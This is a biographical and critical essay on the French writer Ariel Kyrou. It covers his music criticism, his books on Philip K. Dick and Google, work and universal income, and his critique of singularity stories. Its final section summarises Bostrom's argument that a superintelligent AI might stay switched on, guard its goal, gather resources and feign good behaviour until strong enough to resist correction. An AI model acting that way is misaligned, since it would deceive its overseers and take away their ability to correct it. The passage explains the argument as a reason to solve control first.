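# Ariel Kyrou: French journalist, essayist and Multitudes editor writing on technology

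## Career: from the music and counterculture press to Multitudes and the university

Ariel Kyrou is a French journalist and essayist who writes about technology, and in recent years about artificial intelligence, largely by discussing science fiction. He is one of the chief editors of *Multitudes*, a French journal of politics and ideas, and teaches at the University of Versailles Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, near Paris. His books are about electronic music, the novelist Philip K. Dick, Google, the future of work, and the stories people tell about the end of the world. The later ones reflect his belief that the people who build and sell technology also supply the stories through which everyone else pictures it, so critics have to address those stories as well as the machines.

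Kyrou calls such a body of stories an *imaginaire*, which English-speaking scholars usually translate as the noun "imaginary". An imaginary is a shared stock of stories, images and expectations through which people picture something, here technology and the future. It is wider than any one novel or film, so even someone who has never read science fiction has some picture of what a thinking machine would be like. In *Philofictions* (2024), Kyrou argues that facts turn into images and stories the moment people live through them, mixed with memories, fantasies, favourite works and collective myths. He therefore thinks that anyone who ignores imaginaries in the name of reality leaves them to advertisers, propagandists and believers in technical fixes.

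In practice, this means sorting many works by the imaginaries they draw on. In *Entretien avec Ariel Kyrou* (Dufayet, 2025), Kyrou discusses several decades of disaster fiction, including *Soylent Green*, Richard Fleischer's 1973 film about a starving, overcrowded New York. He places the film firmly in an environmental imaginary because it opens on overpopulation and the loss of species, and came out a few months before the first oil shock. But he also finds a fainter technological imaginary in it, rooted in the utopian hope that technology might save people from themselves. He bases this on the film's euthanasia centre, which seems thin evidence. The term "imaginary" is loose, and much depends on who does the sorting. Kyrou acknowledges a larger uncertainty in *Philofictions*, where he writes that nobody knows, scientifically, whether the power of imaginaries is strong, tiny or different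 from person to person, and presents his own faith in it as a bet.

### Actuel and Radio Nova

Kyrou started out in magazines. *Actuel* was the best-known magazine of the French counterculture. Jean-François Bizot took it over in 1970, when it was a small jazz review, and filled it with underground comics, rock, communes and sexual politics. He stopped it in 1975 and relaunched it in 1979 as a monthly of long reportage. Radio Nova followed in 1981 as one of the "free radios", the private stations that appeared as the French state gave up its monopoly on broadcasting.

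*Actuel* and the radio station Nova belonged to the same group, according to an editor's note in Sébastien Broquet's interview with Bernard Zekri, a later director of Nova. Broquet conducted the interview for the *Petit Bulletin*, and Rue89Lyon also carried it. Zekri said that Bizot and his staff had fought for years to bring raï (Algerian popular music), African music, salsa and rap to French listeners, and claimed, roughly, that it was "us and nobody else". He was promoting the station's arrival in Lyon at the time, so his account of the music they championed is more credible than his claim that nobody else did so.

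Kyrou was deputy chief editor of the magazine *Actuel* from 1989 to 1993, according to Beaucage (2003) in *Établir les contacts*, a review essay in the Montreal music journal *Circuit*. This was during the magazine's second run, well after the counterculture's heyday. Beaucage adds that Kyrou founded a company, Moderne Multimédias, about fifteen years before the review, so around 1988. In 2003 he was still a columnist on *Net + ultra*, a programme on the public station France Culture about "cyberculture", which its makers took to mean the culture growing out of the internet, multimedia tools and electronic art. He was therefore covering digital culture for a general audience years before he wrote a book on Google.

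### Techno rebelle: musicians, machines and accidents

In 2002, Denoël published Kyrou's *Techno rebelle*, a 428-page book subtitled *un siècle de musiques électroniques* (a century of electronic music). Kyrou traces the club music of his day back to the avant-gardes of the early twentieth century. He presents the Italian futurists, who wanted to make music out of noise, as ancestors of the noise acts at illegal raves. The book also covers Dada, German experimental rock, free jazz, New York hip-hop, Jamaican dub and contemporary composition. The publisher billed it as much as a manifesto as a work of reference.

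The manifesto favours chance over method. In an opening chapter on his own biases, Kyrou sides with the "anarchy" of John Cage over the "science" of Pierre Boulez. Cage, an American composer, let chance decide parts of his music, while Boulez, a French composer, championed integral serialism, which orders pitch, duration and loudness by fixed series. Kyrou writes that Cage passed his viruses of chance on to Brian Eno and to Holger Czukay of the German band Can. Boulez, in his view, closed off possibilities and helped turn contemporary music, at times, into a sect.

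Kyrou's comments on machines concern status more than sound. Edgard Varèse, Karlheinz Stockhausen and Pierre Schaeffer, pioneers of electronic and recorded music, were already both technicians and composers. Kyrou argues that they therefore had no need to attack the hierarchy that ranks the composer above the person who splices the tape, and that the public took from them only a new art of composition. He sympathizes with the musicians who came to the machines from popular music, without credentials, and wants them to play with the equipment and see what happens. In his account, the English duo Autechre have fun when they compose, without thinking or searching.

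Beaucage disliked nearly all of this, and some of the objections are hard to answer. Eno went to two art schools and played in Cornelius Cardew's Scratch Orchestra, Czukay studied with Stockhausen for three years, and Cage taught at the New School in New York, so the musicians held up as examples of the untrained side had considerable training. Boulez, the supposed professor, once told an interviewer that he had little gift for teaching and believed in chance. Also, an accident with a machine becomes music only when somebody notices that it is worth keeping, and Kyrou's account, at least as Beaucage quotes it, leaves little room for that person. Schaeffer stumbled on *musique concrète*, music made from recorded sounds, but he recognised what he had found and chose to work on it. Cage came to chance after long thought about what composers and performers owe each other.

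Beaucage also complains that Kyrou relied on record sleeves, articles by friends and websites that had already vanished, and that he followed earlier works such as the 1998 film *Modulations* and David Toop's book *Ocean of Sound*. These criticisms should be discounted somewhat, because the review is gleefully unkind and appeared in *Circuit*, a journal of contemporary music, the world Kyrou had called a sect. Beaucage also grants that many of the connections Kyrou draws are legitimate. But the biographical corrections aren't a matter of taste, and they undermine the neat division between the schooled and the free.

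Kyrou warned his readers that he had followed his own bad faith as honestly as he could and did not want to write an encyclopedia. He gave a similar warning 22 years later in *Philofictions*, saying that the essay is close to a political manifesto and that he cannot claim the rigour of a scholar who weighs each assertion for and against. His books are best read as open advocacy, and he leaves it to others to check his claims.

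### Philip K. Dick

By 2007 his main subject was science fiction. That year Climats published *Paranofictions*, whose subtitle presents it as a treatise on how to live in a science-fiction age and echoes Raoul Vaneigem's Situationist handbook of 1967. In *2025 : Entre dystopie et utopie, nous vivons dans un monde de science-fiction*, an interview on a *Le Monde* blog, Joignot (2025) credits the book with recalling how visionary the "speculative fiction" of J. G. Ballard, John Brunner, Norman Spinrad and Philip K. Dick had been from the 1950s to the 1980s. Of these writers, Dick is the most important to Kyrou's later work.

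Dick (1928–1982) was a Californian novelist whose characters can rarely be sure that their world is real or that they are human. The film *Blade Runner* is based on one of his novels. Joignot admires him partly for his predictions, such as a "videophone" that resembles the smartphone and a self-updating newspaper that resembles online magazines. Correct predictions like these prove little unless someone also counts the wrong ones, and science-fiction writers of the period made many of both. Kyrou doesn't base his argument on them. He writes that the fictions that interest him question the present and the future without trying to predict anything.

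Kyrou also wrote *ABC Dick*, an alphabetical guide to Philip K. Dick. The bookseller Omerveilles lists the first edition from Inculte in 2009 and a new edition from ActuSF in 2021, which Kyrou updated and enlarged. The subtitle of the later edition translates as "we live in the words of a science-fiction writer". He co-wrote the documentary *Les Mondes de Philip K. Dick* (2016) for the Franco-German channel Arte. Nova Prod produced it, so the Nova name recurs in his career more than twenty years after he left *Actuel*.

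The passage on the novel *Ubik* (1969) in *Philofictions* shows most clearly what Kyrou takes from Dick. In the novel, household objects slide backwards in time. A modern refrigerator turns into a hulking old model, and an expensive television turns into a radio set. Dick himself brings in Plato, wondering whether the decay confirms the theory of Ideas, which holds that only the perfect type behind each class of things is fully real. For Plato such types are timeless and lie beyond the senses, but in *Ubik* the type behind the television is an older, clumsier machine that a character can touch. Kyrou calls this an ironic reversal and takes it as a reason to count Dick among the philosophers, because the novelist has turned a concept into a situation that a reader can feel and so reopened a question that had gone stale.

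Dick names the theory on the page, so the text supports Kyrou's reading up to this point. Kyrou then adds his own claim that the scene makes us re-examine Plato in the light of planned obsolescence, surveillance and climate change. Obsolescence fits well enough, but a reader could finish the passage without thinking about the climate. Much of Kyrou's criticism starts with a close reading and then applies it to the present, and the second step deserves less confidence than the first.

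### Multitudes

*Multitudes*, where Kyrou is an editor, has political roots in *operaismo*, or "workerism", a current of Italian Marxism in the 1960s. Its thinkers started from what workers did on the factory floor, including wildcat strikes and refusals to work, rather than from the party or the union. They argued that workers' struggles come first and employers reorganise production in response, which reversed the usual order of explanation. Raniero Panzieri, one of the founders, argued that factory machinery is not neutral, because it is built around the employer's need to command. His argument is useful to a critic of digital technology because it suggests asking whom a new system helps to control before asking how clever it is.

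*Multitudes* began in 2000. It has published more than 100 issues, according to *25 years and 100 issues of the journal Multitudes* (2026), the presentation of a 92-minute talk organised by the French journals platform Cairn with the journal. According to this presentation, the aim was to renew the social, ecological and political outlook of a left that had mostly fallen back on defending what it had already won. The journal's topics include ecofeminism, the politics of care, indigenous perspectives, a federal Europe, unorthodox analyses of finance and "digital struggles". Its concrete proposals include a universal income and a "pollen tax", the economist Yann Moulier Boutang's name for a small levy on all financial transactions. The editors say they offer differently formulated questions more than dogmatic certainties. This is the journal's own description of itself, but the list of topics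 supports its claim to be generalist.

According to Dufayet, Kyrou belonged to Multitudes' team of chief editors in January 2025. Three co-directors head the journal: Moulier Boutang, the philosopher Sandra Laugier and the literary scholar Yves Citton.

Kyrou's stated politics fit the journal's programme, though the programme shouldn't be read as a list of his opinions. In *Philofictions* he describes his outlook as "terrestrial and anarchist". He takes "terrestrial" from the philosopher Bruno Latour, and it covers animals and plants as well as people, all of whom depend on the Earth staying habitable. He opposes a predatory capitalism that depends on extraction and that digital systems, he says, now largely steer. He calls this a conviction to share, not a moral judgement. Readers who don't already hold it will want more argument than he sometimes gives, and this matters most where he writes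 about particular companies.

### Teaching and books

Kyrou teaches "imaginaries of the future" at Versailles Saint-Quentin. The interview with Dufayet in *Études littéraires*, a journal of the Université Laval in Quebec, gives a fair idea of his approach. He moves from a novel to a film to an engineer's prophecy, asking of each what future it pictures and what it leaves people able to do. He also presents this material outside his university, as in a 2025 lecture at Orsay on fiction and AI.

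His main books are these:

- *Techno rebelle* (Denoël, 2002), on a century of electronic music
- *Paranofictions* (Climats, 2007), on living in a science-fiction age
- *ABC Dick* (Inculte, 2009; enlarged edition, ActuSF, 2021), on Philip K. Dick
- *Google God* (Inculte, 2010), on Google's power
- *L'emploi est mort, vive le travail !* (Mille et une nuits, 2015), with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, on automation and work
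- *Dans les imaginaires du futur* (ActuSF, 2020; paperback, 2023), on ends of the world, AI, viruses and space, with a closing text by the novelist Alain Damasio
- *Philofictions* (Éditions MF, 2024), on fiction as a form of philosophy
- *Pourquoi lire de la science-fiction et de la fantasy* (ActuSF, 2024), with Jérôme Vincent, a thematic guide to both genres

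## Google, internet users and the future of work

In *Google God* (2010), Kyrou applies his interest in imaginaries to a single company. He argues that to understand Google, one has to know the books its founders and engineers read, many of which are science fiction. The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer summarises the argument and praises it in a review also titled *Google God* (Bortzmeyer, 2010). He had complained that an earlier critic of Google quoted Kant and Plato but knew little about the subject. He thought that Kyrou, who quoted Philip K. Dick, did know the subject and could criticise the company while still explaining why it was so successful.

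### Google's science fiction

Kyrou (2009) had sketched the idea a year before the book in *La mutation androïde de Google*, an article for *Multitudes*. He described a modest-looking product driven by an "insane" imaginary inherited from the artificial intelligence research of the late 1950s. As its symbol he chose the Singularity University, a summer school with Google funding. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and nobody can foresee the future. Kyrou expected this to lead, within one or two generations, to personal information agents, or even robots, that would know everything about us and might become our "best friends". His prediction about software has held up well, since millions of people now talk to an assistant on their phone and some treat it as a friend.

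His evidence that science fiction shaped Google is more uneven. The company once sold phones and tablets under the name Nexus, and in *Blade Runner* the Nexus 6 is a model of android. In *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*, Kyrou (2018) recalls that Andy Rubin, the founder of Android, celebrated the fictional birth date of one of these androids in a January 2016 tweet. The tweet shows that Rubin loves the film, but not that the film changed anything about the phone.

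Kyrou's quotations from the founders are stronger evidence, at least about Google's ambitions. In the early 2000s Larry Page said the ultimate search engine would be as intelligent as people, or more so. In 2004 Sergey Brin said that anyone with all the world's information connected directly to their brain would be better off. Both men were describing a product, and Google has spent heavily on building something like it. But Page's father was a computer scientist who worked on artificial intelligence, so Page could have picked up the idea without reading it in a novel.

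The book then turns to advertising. In Bortzmeyer's summary, Google succeeded at it because its founders disliked and distrusted it. Competitors covered their pages with huge banners that readers grew sick of, while Google chose discreet advertisements that people tolerated. Page and Brin had expressed their distrust in a 1998 paper, writing that advertising would leave search engines "inherently biased towards the advertisers". But discreet advertisements can't fully explain Google's success. Its advertisements also matched what the user had just typed, so a bicycle seller could reach someone looking for a bicycle, and Google auctioned the space, as its rival GoTo.com had done before it.

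### The beekeeper and the bees

Kyrou thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Google serves its users or exploits them. He instead compares Google to a beekeeper and its users to bees, an image he takes from his *Multitudes* colleague Yann Moulier Boutang. The beekeeper exploits the bees but looks after them because he needs them alive and thriving. Unlike battery chickens, the bees are also volunteers, since they fly off each day and return to the hive without anyone forcing them. Bortzmeyer ends his review with this image of users pollinating the great hive of knowledge for free.

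The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff has a much darker view. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that Google takes human experience as free raw material, turns it into data, and sells predictions of what people will do. She compares these people to elephants that poachers kill for their ivory, leaving the carcass.

In both accounts, users produce value without pay, but the accounts differ on whether Google needs those users to do well. I think each is right about a different kind of harm. A search engine that returned poor results would lose its users, so Google has a reason to keep quality up. But users won't leave over a harm they can't see, such as the quiet collection of data about them, so Google's self-interest gives them little protection against it.

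The claim that users return freely has since been tested in court. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others more than $26 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine. Defaults strongly affect which search engine people use. Bing had about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but has a tiny share elsewhere. Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine and had earned its users' trust. Kyrou's image of users as bees and Google as their beekeeper should at least be amended to show that Google also pays to put its hive where the bees already live.

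In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and he allowed it to keep paying for default placement. Google appealed in January 2026. In a separate case in Virginia, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the technology that websites use to sell advertising space. That ruling is less relevant to the bee metaphor, since it mainly concerns publishers, but it fits poorly with the idea that Google succeeded by being discreet.

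In *Révolutions du Net* (Inculte, 2012), Kyrou turned from Google to the people who use the internet. The subtitle, *ces anonymes qui changent le monde*, credits unknown people with changing the world. He was still looking for this kind of agency in *Réinventer le travail sans l'emploi* (Kyrou, 2017), an essay for the Institut Diderot, a French think tank. In it he praises *Washington Post* journalists for using software to check politicians' speeches against databases almost in real time. He compares them to characters in a 1963 story by Dick, in which a fully automated *New York Times* seems to run itself but is actually fed by crafty humans. He concludes that no machine can be separated from its human surroundings.

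### Employment and work: the interviews with Stiegler

The unpaid work of users also lets companies run with few employees. Kyrou points out that Facebook had fewer than 15,000 employees, while General Motors had up to 800,000 in its heyday, and he calls users the unwitting gravediggers of wage labour. This comparison explains why he moved from search engines to the future of work, though two companies can't show what happens to jobs in a whole economy.

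*L'emploi est mort, vive le travail !* (2015), "employment is dead, long live work", is a book in which Kyrou interviews the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. Stiegler, who died in 2020, directed a research institute at the Pompidou Centre and co-founded Ars Industrialis, an association concerned with technology and politics. Kyrou (2015) covered the same argument in a shorter companion interview for the magazine *Society*.

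Stiegler distinguishes employment, which is whatever earns a wage, from work, which is an activity that people care about and through which they develop. In his view, someone looking for a job usually wants the purchasing power rather than the task itself. Losing employment could therefore be good news if people got time and money for work in Stiegler's sense. Kyrou asks whether every day will then be Sunday, and Stiegler says yes, but adds that we will be working all the time. He thinks France's 35-hour week failed because it gave people more time to consume but no new way of relating to their time.

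To pay for this, Stiegler proposes a *contributory income*. He models it on the French scheme for performing-arts workers, who draw benefits between engagements if they have worked enough paid hours, at that time 507 in ten months. He would extend a similar scheme to everyone, beginning with the young. From the age of 18, people would receive an income while they studied or trained. To renew it, they would have to pass exams or use their abilities in an association, a cooperative, a company or a public service.

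Kyrou presses Stiegler on whether the scheme just makes insecure contracts the norm. Stiegler replies that insecurity is spreading anyway, and that he is defending the scheme's principles more than its current state. His reply seems fair, but it leaves open who decides what counts as a contribution. An office that can stop someone's income for contributing too little could end up acting much like an employer.

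Stiegler wanted to test the idea before extending it. Ferreira (2016) reports in *For a “disruption, European style”* that Stiegler and the politician Patrick Braouezec presented a plan for Plaine Commune, a group of towns north of Paris with about 400,000 inhabitants. Some critics on the left object to the theory itself. *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, by Solange Manche, is a critique of the contributory economy published in the journal *Radical Philosophy*. "Proletarianisation" is Stiegler's word for people losing their knowledge and skills to machines and procedures. Her title refers to a real weakness in his scheme, because people could recover their skills while the same companies went on owning the machines.

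### The automation forecast

All of this assumes that jobs are about to disappear. In the *Society* interview, Stiegler cites research estimating that 30% to 50% of jobs will be lost within ten to twenty years. For France, he relies on the consultancy Roland Berger, which expected automation to replace a fifth of jobs, or three million, by 2025. He doubts that new activities will make up for these losses as they did in the past. He thinks the new machines, unlike those in Chaplin's *Modern Times*, don't need people to complete them.

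Kyrou is more careful in his own essay. He traces the big numbers to a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who examined 702 occupations and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk. He notes that they measured what machines could technically do, not what employers will do, which also depends on cost, wages, the benefits of switching, regulation and public acceptance. Researchers at the OECD put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. According to Kyrou, their figure is lower because they looked at specific tasks, and one major task that a machine can't do makes automating the whole job unlikely.

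Kyrou thinks the OECD figure is too low for the longer term, because it covers only repetitive tasks. But he also recalls an official French report of 1978 that predicted a collapse in the occupations that later grew the most. After giving these reasons for caution, he calls a return to full employment impossible, which doesn't follow from them.

The date set for the French part of the forecast has passed, and the forecast looks wrong. Unemployment was about 10% when Kyrou published his essay and between 7% and 8% in 2025, according to the national statistics institute, INSEE. About 69% of people aged 15 to 64 were in work, the highest share since the series began in 1975. In the United States, payroll jobs rose from about 136 million in 2013 to more than 158 million at the start of 2026, and unemployment in January 2026 was 4.3%. The net loss of jobs Stiegler expected had not happened, though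 Roland Berger may still have been right about automation, since machines certainly took over some tasks in those years.

The journal's forecasting was no better. An article listed in Multitudes' *Archives par mot-clé : care*, apparently from about 2015, predicted a spectacular surge in unemployment, even among the best educated.

Kyrou's main example was the Adidas "SpeedFactory", a highly automated shoe plant in Germany, which he described in 2017 as the ancestor of Philip K. Dick's automated newspaper. Adidas announced in 2019 that it would close the plant and its American counterpart, and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia.

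I don't think the question is settled, though. Frey and Osborne's twenty-year period runs until 2033, and AI systems that can do a large part of an office job are only a few years old. Job totals from 2025 are weak evidence of what those systems will do by then. But the record does undermine the confidence of 2015, when Stiegler spoke of the decline of employment as a matter of arithmetic.

Kyrou has better evidence that the middle of the labour market is shrinking. He cites figures from the Institut Montaigne, another think tank, showing that the number of childminders and similar workers in France rose from about 176,000 in 1990 to 663,800 in 2012, while jobs for secretaries and unskilled factory workers collapsed. In the United States, mid-level jobs fell from 60% of employment in 1970 to 45% in 2012. He concludes that society should pay more for care and teaching, which demand an intelligence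 that economists wrongly call unproductive. This argument holds up whether or not employment is dying, but he is guessing when he adds that no machine will ever replace that intelligence.

### Universal income

Kyrou and Stiegler disagree about whether an income should come with conditions. In *Les clés d’un nouveau modèle social*, Kyrou and Moulier Boutang (2017) call for an unconditional income large enough to live on. They want it to help build a "contributory society", a term close to Stiegler's vocabulary, but nobody would have to prove a contribution to receive it. The beekeeper metaphor also applies here. If everyone already pollinates the economy without pay, a universal income is late payment for that work, and the article on exploding unemployment calls it a "pollination income". I find this argument better than the one from job losses because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

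A universal income would be hard to fund. Allegre and Sterdyniak (2016), in *Le revenu universel*, estimate that one version would cost 588 billion euros a year. After savings on other benefits, the state would need about 480 billion more, or 22% of French GDP, which they call unrealistic in practice. They would rather loosen the conditions for existing income support and guarantee everyone a job.

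Kyrou envisages a larger sum, eventually 1,100 to 1,500 euros a month. For roughly 52 million adults, that would cost between 690 and 940 billion euros a year before any savings. The gross figure overstates the burden because much of the money would go back to the people who paid the extra tax, but the government would still have to collect that tax.

He admits that it is impossible to finance in the very short term. He proposes Moulier Boutang's pollen tax, perhaps starting with a European tax on high-frequency trading. But high-frequency trading exists only because each trade costs almost nothing. When Sweden taxed financial transactions in the 1980s, much of the trading moved to London. Any estimate of what the pollen tax would raise has to allow for trades that would stop or move abroad, which could easily be most of them.

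Some of the opposition comes from Kyrou's own side of politics. Attac, a campaign group best known for wanting to tax finance, has published a criticism of the fashionable idea that the digital revolution is ending work and that a basic income will let people get by. It is aimed at a book by the sociologist Raphaël Liogier, but much of the criticism also applies to Kyrou. The rival programme is to share out employment by cutting working hours and defending labour law, instead of giving up on it.

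French voters have shown little enthusiasm for a universal income so far. Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate in 2017, campaigned on a version of it and won about 6% of the vote. In *Time for a universal income*, Kyrou, Brun and Moulier-Boutang (2022) observed that the idea was central to the presidential debates in South Korea but not in France. The article introduced a set of articles in Multitudes' *Let's vote universal income!* (2022), which also covered a cash experiment in Kenya and what such an income would mean for women. The contributors disagreed on the design, as the abstracts in Multitudes' *Majeure 86. Votons revenu universel !* (2022) show. One wanted an unconditional payment at the level of the minimum wage. Another proposed a costed scheme with a variable payment, somewhere between a basic income and a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings.

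Kyrou's more distinctive approach was to ask novelists about universal income. In 2022 *Multitudes* published a conversation on the subject with the science fiction writers Alain Damasio, Catherine Dufour and Norbert Merjagnan. Economists can estimate how many people would work fewer hours if they had a guaranteed income, but they have little to say about how those people would spend the extra time. A novelist can at least make some of the possibilities vivid.

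## Superintelligence and the two stories of the end of the world

In spring 2015, the year of his book with Stiegler, *Multitudes* published Kyrou's article "Les robots sont des personnes comme les autres" ("Robots are people like any others"). His later remarks suggest what he meant by the title. He told Dufayet that in science fiction strongly marked by Philip K. Dick, being human begins with empathy and care for others, a standard that a machine could meet and a person could fail. In 2018 he gave the example of Deckard, who hunts androids in *Blade Runner* and whom Kyrou finds less human than some of them.

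In the same issue, Müller and Simpson (2015), in *Réguler les robots-tueurs, plutôt que les interdire*, argued that governments should regulate autonomous weapons instead of banning them, because such weapons could reduce deaths in war. They would allow a weapon only if it exposed civilians to less risk than human soldiers would. As with medicines, the people who make, license and use the weapons would be responsible for wrongful deaths. The journal's editors added that they didn't share this optimism about international regulation. An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong person without being a person or more intelligent than one.

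Kyrou's 2018 text on AI imaginaries starts from a report that the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered to the French government that March. Villani wrote that the alliance of fiction and research is probably the essence of what we call AI, and his team printed short science fiction stories between the chapters. In one, by Anne-Caroline Paucot, a robot pizza seller knows a customer's medical history and advises her against chilli. If she insists, her insurance penalty will be 30%. In another, by Olivier Paquet, networked AIs look after an island's ecosystem, and the characters dismiss a "SuperBrain Project" as a toy for researchers. Kyrou takes the second story as a hint that Europe should develop its own imaginary of AI, in line with its environmental aims, to counter the dream of a superintelligence.

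Kyrou regrets that Villani didn't examine how such imaginaries work in Silicon Valley, and tries to do so himself. In 2016 Elon Musk warned that machines would outclass us so far that we would be like their pets. The next year Mark Zuckerberg called apocalyptic scenarios irresponsible. Kyrou suspects that the quarrel was mostly for show. Both men were backing projects to connect brains to computers, and he thinks both reduce intelligence to performance and believe that technology gives people superpowers. He has a point about their shared tastes, but they really disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, and one of them may be right about that regardless of those tastes.

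### Two apocalypses

*Dans les imaginaires du futur* (2020) is about two collective stories. In the first, technology carries humans past every limit until machines overtake or absorb them. In the second, species and resources run out. Kyrou told Dufayet that the first story petrifies us by exceeding limits and the second by returning to them. Together they cause an implosion that leaves a person inert, a state he calls *sidération* (stunned paralysis).

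If machines will solve all of humanity's problems, Kyrou asks, what is left for us to do except adore them? And if collapse is certain, effort looks just as pointless. He has in mind the French "collapsologists" Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who argued in a 2015 book that figures on pollution, biodiversity and resources all point towards the end of the present economic and social system. He feels closer to them than to the believers in machines, and notes that they recommend mutual aid rather than the war of all against all found in so many films.

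Kyrou does not treat every environmental disaster story as environmentalist. He distinguishes the "world without us" from "us without a world". The first is a misanthropic vision in which life flourishes once people are gone, as in Jean-Pierre Andrevon's *Le Monde enfin*. In the second, people hang on in a world that no longer regenerates, as in Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. He admires that novel but finds it close to reactionary, because almost everything good in it is left over from the past. He likes the film *Interstellar* less, because its characters give up on the Earth and leave to colonise another planet. The film also shows that the two stories of the end of the world can merge, with the ruin of the Earth serving as the argument for more technology.

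*Sidération* is a claim about how stories affect people, so researchers can test it, though Kyrou doesn't. Others at his journal, Multitudes, call for empirical work on how the idea of collapse affects people and what they do with it, in the introduction to a set of articles on collapse that appears in *Tous les articles par Cyprien Tasset*.

Existing experiments give mixed results. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short climate interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information was the most effective at getting people to share a climate message on social media, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that funded tree planting. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI and human extinction to some of their roughly 10,800 British and American participants. These readers became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about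 present harms such as bias and misinformation. Bad news about the climate thus seems to encourage easy actions and discourage those that take more effort, at least during an online survey. This partly supports Kyrou's idea but falls well short of showing paralysis, and neither team tested the two stories together, which is the combination he worries about.

*Multitudes* has also published *For a critical culture of AI*, a collective response to helplessness. It is an appeal to artists, engineers, philosophers and citizens to learn about the AI that already influences them before they declare an emergency. The advice is sensible, though people can study a system and be alarmed by it at the same time.

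### The case against the singularity

Kyrou's objection to the singularity goes back at least to 2009. The abstract of Kyrou's *Multitudes* article on Google calls it a "dogma" that life depends not on matter itself but on how matter is organised, and so on information. The roboticist Hans Moravec took this idea to its conclusion in *Mind Children* (1988), where he imagined moving a human mind into a robot. Kyrou calls this dualism and thinks Moravec's books rather mad. "Dogma" seems too hasty, though, because people can be wrong about this question without being religious about it. Philosophers known as functionalists have argued since the 1960s that a mental state depends on what it does, whatever it is made of, and other philosophers have disputed this.

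Kyrou's main example is Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction novelist who presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a NASA-sponsored conference in 1993. In Kyrou's summary, Vinge says humans will either refuse to merge with the machines about to overtake them and die out, or merge and become something nobody can foresee. Kyrou thinks the paper has no scientific substance and presents fictional hypotheses as established truths.

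He contrasts it with Vinge's own novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters were inside bubbles where time stops when humanity ended, and emerge onto an almost empty Earth. The plot follows an inquiry into the death of a woman who was shut out of her bubble and lived alone for some forty years. The characters also wonder why everyone else vanished. One believes that humanity raised its own intelligence and passed to a higher state. Another says that science let every human act like a small god until the Earth could no longer sustain it. Others suggest aliens or an asteroid. Kyrou concludes that Vinge was almost more rational as a novelist than as a scientist.

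This contrast leads to his distinction between transhumanism, the movement to take humans beyond their biological limits through technology, and posthumanism. For Kyrou, posthumanism is the open question of what might come after classical humanism, and some of its many possible answers involve no machines. In Richard Matheson's *I Am Legend* (1954), for example, the last ordinary man discovers that some of the infected are becoming a new kind of human, and that he is now the anomaly. Transhumanism, as Kyrou describes it, does not leave the question open. He admits that he long had trouble telling the two apart, and he still sometimes confuses them. When Dufayet asks whether one of Moravec's titles is explicitly posthumanist, he says yes, although he elsewhere calls Moravec's metal immortality transhumanist.

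He also regards transhumanism as a new faith that combines the biblical pattern of a world ending so that another can begin, imagery drawn from Christ, and blind trust in future algorithms. Dufayet recalls, for example, that Ray Kurzweil, asked whether God exists, replied "not yet". Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a religious movement around a future AI deity.

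Some of this case doesn't match the lecture. Vinge discussed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including networks that "wake up", links between people and computers, and biology. He also considered that the singularity might never happen, and described the signs we should expect to see in that case. He called physical extinction one possibility among others, such as superhuman machines treating us as we treat animals. He was certainly too confident, but he offered more than two outcomes. The comparison with the novel is also uneven, because a lecturer is expected to argue for something, and so can be wrong, while a novelist can give each theory to a different character and never choose between them.

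The dating is also off. Kyrou told Dufayet that people tend to trace the transhumanist movement to Vinge's lecture, though he named some forerunners, including the theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. But the biologist Julian Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" in its modern sense by 1957. Max More co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and set out transhumanism as a philosophy in a 1990 essay. All of this came before Vinge's lecture, and many early transhumanists cared more about living longer than about superintelligent machines. Kyrou treats the lecture as the key to the movement, but if transhumanism didn't come from Vinge, refuting him leaves much of it unanswered.

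### Bostrom's argument without the faith

Even if Kyrou is right about the religious imagery, that wouldn't show that superintelligence is impossible or safe, because people can come to a true belief for bad reasons. Still, if engineers expect a superintelligence only because they grew up on films about one, their confidence is poor evidence that it is coming. But an argument that anyone can inspect doesn't depend on the confidence of the person who made it.

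The summary of an article on animals, humans and AI in Multitudes' *Archives par mot-clé : robots* suggests that fear of AI may instead be an animal reaction to an imagined predator, and that the real threat is often human. This explanation of the fear is about as plausible as the biblical one, but neither helps much in predicting what the machines will do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He argues that almost any level of this skill could go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have goals that humans would approve of. He also argues that certain steps help with nearly every goal. A machine that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires more resources is more likely to succeed, whether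 it is meant to cure diseases or make paperclips. If a machine planned far better than people do, it could take these steps against our wishes, and could behave well until it was strong enough to act openly. We might then be unable to correct it. Bostrom concludes that people must solve the problem of control before building such a machine.

Kyrou asks what we could do except adore the machines, and Bostrom's answer is to work out how to control them first. His argument doesn't require a merger with machines or faith in a happy ending, and he doubted that brain implants would lead to superintelligence.

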